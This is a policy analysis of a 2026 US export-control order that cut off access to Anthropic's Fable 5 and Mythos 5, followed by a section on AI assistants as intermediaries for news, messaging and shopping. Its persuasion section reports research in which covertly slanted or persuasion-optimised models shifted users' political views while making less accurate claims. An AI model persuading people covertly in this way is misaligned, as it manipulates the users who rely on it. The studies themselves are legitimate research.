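On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was reacting to a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

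The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Chatham House noted that the partners were all American. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, so for several days a few organisations could use Mythos 5 while nobody could use Fable 5.

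Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the controls ended, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work with government testers, supplying computing power for government research, and sharing reports on misuse with officials before publishing them. Some of this work continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the suspension added. But the government had gained influence over the provider as well as over foreign users.

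### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. This was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

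The order depended on two new legal claims. One was that a model is itself a controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that earlier rules had covered at most a model's weights (its trained parameters). The Biden administration put weights on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Export controls make sense for weights because someone who copies them abroad has taken the whole model, but a customer who uses Fable 5 through an API never receives them.

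The order therefore also relied on the claim that using a model is an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a prompt and its reply count as a release, a Canadian engineer in Seattle who asks Fable 5 to check some code causes an export to Canada.

Commerce had taken a different view for years. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that customers who use software on a remote computer do not receive an export if they get neither the underlying technology nor the source code. All three were still on its website in June 2026. A 2016 rule added that merely potential access to a technology does not release it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use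 under export control, a bill that would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

The first of the government's two possible replies is that a model's answers can be controlled technology, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify, and a foreign spy agency could obtain them through an API without ever having the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought this gave the order a plausible legal framework. But this argument would justify blocking dangerous answers rather than all use by foreigners, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate those answers from the rest. The letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

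The second reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If a rival with enough access can rebuild the model, giving access may amount to releasing it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners in the United States exempts a program's machine-readable form, even though skilled engineers can work backwards from it to the source code.

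The order was also far broader than the regulation it cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order covered Britons and Canadians too, and Mayer Brown called this breadth unprecedented.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute and that a model's answers might count as "informational materials", which another law protects from economic sanctions.

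Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers. Anthropic never sued over the order. So no judge decided whether using a model is an export, and Commerce could make the same claim again.

### The security case and the objections

The government had reason to worry about this class of model. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. If those safeguards failed, the first clear evidence might be an attack on a hospital or a power grid, so officials had an argument for acting on an early warning.

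Rozenshtein summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In this account, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the weakness. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and when the company refused, they reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor. It found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results as the report. Anthropic also said that government researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extremely strong. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of the research, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's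 *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

The public technical evidence favours Anthropic on this weakness, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and officials may have had reasons they could not publish. The order's design is easier to judge. Export law applies only to foreigners, so it was a poor tool for withdrawing a defective product. The order barred foreigners from the model, although an American criminal could exploit a faulty safeguard just as well. It also barred some of Anthropic's engineers, who might have been needed to fix the safeguard.

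Critics also suspected that the government was acting on a grudge. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its supply-chain-risk label, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts do not establish why Commerce acted, but a published standard for all developers would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss. Only days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against political favouritism. He and the government therefore agreed that this power should exist but disagreed about how to use it.

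### Trusted partners and unpublished rules

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, which had asked it to delay a wider launch. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

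OpenAI had received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, but it might not have felt free to refuse when Anthropic, its main rival, had just lost two models in one evening. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, therefore calls the system de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to much the same conclusion and cited the treatment of GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

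By mid-July the White House was also choosing who got early access to the most powerful models, according to two unnamed people in a CNBC report that appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Previously, Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners, and OpenAI had chosen the members of a similar programme, Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. The report and the denial could both be accurate, since approving a list of early users is formally different from approving a release.

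Who the trusted partners are, and how a company becomes one, is unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The June order does not define the term, and it does not say how long partners may use a model before everyone else. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could in principle stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely. (Many news reports described the 30-day review as coming before public release, but the order places it before release to trusted partners and sets no date for the public.)

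In August an official said the Trump administration's AI framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. In September a coalition from the left and right called for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read it were large, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Small developers cannot design models to meet rules they cannot read, so secrecy may add to the market's existing tendency towards concentration. Large companies also gain if the government's trust becomes a selling point.

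On 13 October, when the framework was still unpublished, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.) The question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In the June order, the American government asks developers to give its agencies access before any other trusted partner, so the British institute would get access later. An ally could then end up relying on American assurances about a model that its citizens were about to use.

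By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to put some of this into law, according to the newsletter Transformer, and none had passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on approval by requiring developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

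A statute could replace private letters with published criteria and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review, mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule a restriction. These safeguards would mostly protect American companies and citizens from arbitrary decisions. They might do little for a hospital in Spain, because a law with clear rules and fair hearings can still exclude foreigners.

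### Other denials of service

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The licence applies to the chips, which are physical goods, so the argument that remote use is not an export seems weaker against this rule than against the Fable 5 letter.

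The effects of such a rule appear slowly. A company that loses rented chips keeps its existing models but takes longer to train new ones. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips rented overseas.

Providers also exclude countries on their own initiative. OpenAI began blocking API use from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies whose majority owners are in China or other unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. Rules based on location make a service less convenient and leave companies without a contract, but a determined individual can easily evade them. OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT in Russia, yet ChatGPT leads there among the chatbots that Momentic tracks.

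Economic sanctions target people rather than products. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American companies generally may not provide services to someone under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

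Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. That leaves open whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. Nobody disputes that US sanctions ended Khan's use of a basic office tool in the Netherlands.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that, in the same year, Microsoft promised its European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services. The promise has some value, since a company's resistance makes an order harder to issue. But Anthropic had 90 minutes, and the court had not ruled on Legion's lawsuit when Fable 5 became available again. A customer would need a replacement long before a court ruled.

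### Allies and rivals

The table compares the cases by who lost access and what else they could use.

| Case | Who made the decision | Who lost access | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government for foreigners; Anthropic for everyone else | All users, including those in allied countries | Older Claude models and competing models |
| Rented chips, November 2026 | The US government | Chinese companies whose suppliers lack a licence | Chinese chips and others already in China |
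| Country restrictions | OpenAI and Anthropic | Customers in China and some other countries | Domestic and open-weight models |
| International Criminal Court email | The US government, through sanctions; who closed the account is unclear | One official | A Swiss email service |

The United States has different aims for rivals and allies. Its restrictions on China are lasting and are meant to slow Chinese AI companies. Allies regained access to Fable 5 within three weeks, and Washington has discussed giving them more. After the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration resumed plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a trusted-partner scheme for countries.

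A sudden cut-off can hurt an ally more than a rival. Chinese companies already have their own chatbots and models because they have long been unable to rely on American ones, so the United States has little left to withdraw from them except chips. Britain, Brazil and most of Europe, by contrast, use American chatbots almost exclusively. According to Chatham House, the EU negotiated for weeks to obtain Mythos, accepted an offer in early June and lost access within days. Rostoum, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, concluded that allies who build their operations on American frontier models can lose them through a decision they cannot appeal.

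The June case is also a mild example. Users lost access to only two new models, and the EU still had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have become dependent on it. Most customers in effect lost only the difference in quality between Fable 5 and the next best model. An order covering every American provider would be far more damaging, but it would also cost those providers much of their foreign revenue.

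Governments have responded by trying both to take part in the system and to depend on it less. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, the same week Washington was restricting their access to models. The United Arab Emirates asked to help set the standards for access. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't". Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that more businesses were considering open-weight models as a fallback, although the most capable ones were Chinese.

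Anthropic's response to the June order could make another order more likely. HSF Kramer found that during the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. In June the company could not separate foreigners from Americans, so American businesses also lost Fable 5 and had a reason to want it back. A provider that knows its users' nationality could comply with the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and the government would face much less opposition at home.

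## AI between people and their news, messages and purchases

A government or owner gains more from controlling an AI provider if people depend on that provider to follow the news, write to each other and buy things. How much they depend on it varies with how many people use the service and what it decides for them.

### What makes a service an intermediary

An intermediary can have up to four powers. It can select which sources or sellers a user sees, rank them, rewrite what they say, and act for the user by sending a message or paying for something.

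Suppose someone wants a new kettle. A search engine lists pages for ten kettles, and the shopper can open any of them and read the seller's own description. A chatbot reads the pages and recommends two kettles in its own words, so the shopper doesn't see the other eight without asking about them. An AI agent can choose a kettle and order it.

| Service | Selects | Ranks | Rewrites | Acts | What the user can still check |
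|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page of search links | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Every page on the list |
| AI summary above search links | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The cited pages and the links below |
| Chatbot answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The cited pages, if there are any |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The purchase or message it submits for approval |

Search engines have always had power over what people read, because few users look past the first results, but users can still find a page that has been pushed down the list. If a chatbot leaves a fact out of its answer, they would need another source to notice.

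### How many people get news from AI

The *Digital News Report* is a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). The share who use a chatbot for news at least once a week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, but only 1 per cent, or about one weekly user in ten, call AI their main source of news (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

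Chatbots are still far behind the older routes to news. Social media and video networks reach 54 per cent of respondents, television 52 per cent and news organisations' own websites and apps 51 per cent, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

It is hard to say how fast the gap will close. Chatbots will reach half of respondents in about 13 years if use keeps growing by three percentage points a year, or in under five if it keeps growing by the same proportion each year. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reported no rise in Britain or the United States.

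Chatbots are used for news by 17 per cent of the youngest group, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest. The share is also higher among the most intensive news consumers, at 18 per cent, than among people who get news once a day, at 7 per cent.

Of those who use chatbots for news, 42 per cent ask follow-up questions, 35 per cent ask for the latest news and 34 per cent ask for summaries. A third ask whether a news source is reliable. Answering that question gives a provider an unusual kind of influence, because the answer may affect how the user reads that source from then on.

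These figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but not the AI summaries that search engines place above their links, which people see without choosing to. *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, found that 54 per cent of people surveyed in six countries in 2025 had seen an AI answer in a search engine during the previous week. Many of those searches were not about news. Google does not show its summaries, called AI Overviews, for some searches about breaking stories, but it does show them for background questions about the same events. For example, a reader looking for the latest on a war may get links to newspapers, while one who asks how the war began may get a summary written by Google's AI.

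### Occasional use and reliance

A person relies on an assistant for news if they have no other regular source that would reveal what the assistant left out or got wrong. Someone who asks an assistant about a story they have just seen on television is not relying on it in this sense.

The survey suggests that most current chatbot users also have other sources. It found that 10 per cent of people get news from chatbots, 54 per cent from social media or video networks, and 56 per cent from at least one of the three. About eight in ten chatbot users therefore also get news from social media or video networks (roughly seven to nine in ten, allowing for rounding). A second source may not be a good one, but it makes omissions easier to notice.

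In the 27 markets where the survey asked, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, so a little over two-fifths of chatbot news users claim to do so regularly. Among all respondents, 19 per cent said they always or often click through from search and 17 per cent from social media. These shares are higher mostly because so few people use chatbots for news. Chatbot users are more likely than users of search and social media to click through to verify the story or learn about its source, and less likely to do so for more detail.

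The Reuters Institute warns that respondents may overstate how often they check. Current users are also unusually interested in news. If chatbots spread to people who follow the news less closely, the average user will probably have fewer other sources and check less often.

Trust in news from chatbots is also higher among people who use them, at 44 per cent compared with 20 per cent of all respondents. It is unclear whether people start using chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. If they come to trust them through use, they would check chatbots' answers less as they gained experience.

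### How often the answers are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of how AI assistants handle news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to ASIS International. They looked for factual errors, poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact. The answers came from the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025.

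According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the AI-generated answers they checked. Sourcing problems, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it, were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 per cent.

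All four assistants in the EBU (2025) study made many mistakes, but Gemini made far more than the others. It had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, while the other three averaged about 35 per cent, assuming each assistant gave a quarter of the answers. The gap was wider for sourcing. The EBU and BBC reported serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25 per cent of every other assistant's. These figures partly contradict the EBU's conclusion that the problem is systemic and not tied to any one assistant.

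The study has some limitations. The judges worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for the public's attention. They also told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which created more chances for sourcing errors. The assistants have changed greatly since mid-2025, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current error rates.

The harm from concentration depends partly on whether different assistants make the same mistakes. When one chatbot invents a quotation, a second will probably not invent the same one, so a user who compares them can spot the problem. If nearly everyone used a single assistant, its mistakes would reach nearly everyone. Wrong citations are particularly harmful because users say they verify claims by checking the source, and they learn little if the cited page is about something else.

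### Clicks and cited sources

For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, and about 18 per cent of these produced an AI summary.

People clicked a search result on 15 per cent of visits to the results page when there was no summary and on 8 per cent when there was one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 per cent of those visits. The share of visits that led to a website was therefore at most 9 per cent with a summary, at least 40 per cent lower than without one. People also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26 per cent against 16).

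Some of that difference would exist without the summaries. Google shows them more often for long searches phrased as questions, and many such questions have short answers that need no further reading. A stronger test would randomly show summaries to half of the people making the same searches. Pew's data also cover all subjects, so they do not measure how many visits news publishers lost.

The 1 per cent figure is far lower than the two-fifths of chatbot news users who say they regularly click through. The measures are very different, since the first is based on visits to a search page and the second on people who chose to ask a chatbot about news. Even so, the gap is a reason to treat the survey answers as an upper limit.

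Fewer clicks mean less advertising and fewer subscriptions for publishers, whose reporting the assistants need. A publisher can block an assistant's software from reading its site, but the assistant may then cite a rival, so a publisher that acts alone risks losing visibility. If many assistants competed, a publisher could block one and still appear in the others.

Evidence on whether AI narrows the range of sources is mixed. Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together accounted for 15 per cent of the sources in Google's AI summaries and 17 per cent of those in ordinary search results. News sites made up 5 per cent of both. By this measure, the summaries were no more concentrated than the search results.

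Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied more than 366,000 citations in about 65,000 answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models that search the web. The answers came from a public website where people compare the models. About 9 per cent of the citations were to news organisations, and most of these went to a small number of outlets. The cited outlets leaned to the left, and the models rarely cited unreliable ones. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets significantly affected which answers people preferred. Users may therefore give providers little commercial reason to choose sources carefully, and may offer little resistance if a provider changes its choices.

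### Whether conversations change opinions

Researchers usually test persuasion by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement, having them talk to a model that argues for it, and asking again. A control group talks about something else. The effect is the difference between the groups, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations with the models lasted about nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a short message written by the same model. When the researchers chose the model, training and instructions for maximum effect, conversations shifted opinions by almost 16 points on average.

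A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims in their replies, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

Opinions about candidates in the 2024 US presidential election were harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the vote. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points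 among opposing voters. Americans had probably already heard more about their candidates, so a model would have less to add.

In these experiments, researchers instructed the models to persuade participants and paid the participants to keep talking. Ordinary users can close a chatbot they find preachy. A slanted assistant would more plausibly influence people while helping them with something else.

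In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot while forming opinions on little-known political topics and dividing a city's budget between services. Some participants got a neutral model, and others got one with a hidden liberal or conservative slant. People's opinions and budgets moved towards their model's slant, even when it was opposed to their own party. They were probably easier to sway because they had few existing opinions on the topics, but people often consult AI assistants about unfamiliar subjects.

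Writing suggestions can also change opinions without any argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences, favouring one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues studied 2,582 people writing on subjects such as the death penalty, and again found that views moved towards the suggestions. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

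These two sets of experiments support different parts of the claim. Open persuasion by a model resembles a political campaign, and rival campaigns can respond using rival models, but nothing automatically counters a hidden slant in a popular assistant. If ten assistants with similar numbers of users were slanted in different directions, their effects on public opinion would partly cancel out. With one dominant assistant, there would be no comparable effects to offset its slant.

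The researchers deliberately made the models in their experiments one-sided, whereas tests of commercial models have found clear national differences mainly on a few sensitive subjects. The experiments therefore show what a provider could do to opinions if it tried, but they don't measure how slanted real products are or how chatbots affect opinions now.

### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Messaging apps let AI companies reach people who may never download a separate chatbot. Until January 2026, Meta let companies offer AI assistants on WhatsApp through its business interface, which airlines and shops use to message customers. People could write to ChatGPT much as they would to a friend, and OpenAI said that over 50 million had done so, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

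On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface. The terms took full effect on 15 January 2026, leaving only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI.

The Italian competition authority had opened a case against Meta in July 2025 because Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp and given it more prominence than competing services. In November the authority extended the case to the new terms, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while it investigated. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) said that the ban in Meta's terms might limit access to the chatbot market and do irreparable harm to competition before the case was over.

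The European Commission opened its own investigation in December and sent Meta formal objections in February. Meta readmitted rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee in March and offered them a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the earlier ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms in force before October (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

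The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, argued that without the order the market might have tipped in one company's favour before the Commission finished its investigation (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019. Italy's regulator closed its own case in June because the Commission's investigation now covered Italy as well (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*).

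Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach". It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free, while many European businesses still had to pay (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban, and that the fees gave rivals meaningful access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

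Meta's argument that rivals do not need WhatsApp is fairly strong for OpenAI, because the 50 million people who had ever used ChatGPT on WhatsApp are equal to about 4 per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The argument is weaker for a small company such as Luzia, whose Spanish assistant began on WhatsApp and has no comparable audience elsewhere. The order therefore probably matters less to the companies that run today's largest chatbots than to those that might challenge them.

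ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp in Europe, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, its lawyers at Slaughter and May announced. The court could reverse the interim order, since it has suspended one of this kind before, as Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* points out. For now, the case shows that the owner of a messaging app can exclude competing assistants, and that a regulator can readmit them within months, whereas search engines that challenged Google waited years for a remedy.

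The dispute is about which assistants people can talk to on WhatsApp, not about messages between friends, where AI agents could have a more direct role. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, OpenAI plans to give its agents their own email addresses so that a user can copy one into a conversation. Everyone else in the conversation would then be sending their messages to a provider they had not chosen.

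### Personal agents

A personal agent works on ongoing tasks between conversations, using accounts its owner has connected. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. OpenAI announced its competing agents, called Dots, at the end of that month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*).

Dots were at first available only to individuals on ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company limited access because the agents need a lot of computing power. On 2 December OpenAI extended access to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), more efficient models made this possible.

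OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes agents called Dots that can, for example, detect a rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. A Dot can also find that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and request a refund once the user approves. Subscribers in the United States can let a Dot pay through a feature called Wallet, with their approval. Dots can also log in to websites with stored passwords.

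Requiring a user's approval before an agent acts limits what the agent can do, but mostly protects against unwanted purchases. The agent has most of its influence earlier, when it chooses which options to consider. A user who approves a new internet contract sees its price and terms but not the companies that the agent never considered, and looking for those would take much of the time that the agent was meant to save.

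Few people use personal agents so far. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in about six weeks (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is fast growth, but the total is less than 3 per cent of the two countries' population, and people who open an account do not necessarily let the agent shop for them. The idea that people will make their purchases through AI is still mostly a forecast.

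### How shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and asked several leading models to buy everyday products. They randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews, labels and position on the page, so any effect of these features on the models' choices came from the features themselves.

The AI shopping agents responded sensibly to price and ratings, though some responded much more strongly than others. They were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. A product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices, but the favoured position differed between models. A seller that used AI to make small changes to its product description in response to the agents' behaviour sometimes gained a substantial share of sales.

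In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues tested a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents and made payments. The models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality.

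Such habits matter more when few agents do the shopping. If one agent handles 60 per cent of all agents' purchases, and a quirk raises one seller's share of its choices by 10 percentage points, that seller gains six points of all agents' purchases. If the agent handled 5 per cent, the same quirk would add half a point, and other agents might have quirks that favoured other sellers.

Both experiments used artificial markets and models from 2025, and newer agents may compare offers more carefully. The agents' preferences were also accidental. A provider that sold advertising or ran its own shop would have a reason to create preferences deliberately, and the experiments suggest that its users might not notice.

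### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon is a powerful intermediary because it ranks competing sellers' products and charges the sellers for advertisements. A shopper who uses an AI agent does not look at the advertisements and may ignore the ranking. Agents therefore threaten existing intermediaries as well as creating new ones.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow this in its store. Perplexity went ahead and declined to make the assistant identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. It alleged that Comet broke Amazon's terms of service, worsened the shopping experience and endangered customers' privacy, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity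 replied that Amazon wanted to stifle a rival to its own AI tools and keep showing people advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

The main legal question was whether Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district court provisionally barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the assistant needed Amazon's permission even when customers had let it into their own accounts.

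An appeals court reversed this on 4 August because of how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court therefore treated the user as the one accessing Amazon and the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of such browsers criminals.

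The ruling may protect other agents less. The court stressed that it was not creating a general rule for AI agents, and left open what would happen if a provider's servers contacted the shop. Dots keep working after their owner has closed the app, so they presumably run at least partly on OpenAI's servers. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service as a contract and block agents technically.

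In September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon soon returned to the lower court and accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling depended on which machines contacted Amazon, so new evidence about those servers could affect the result.

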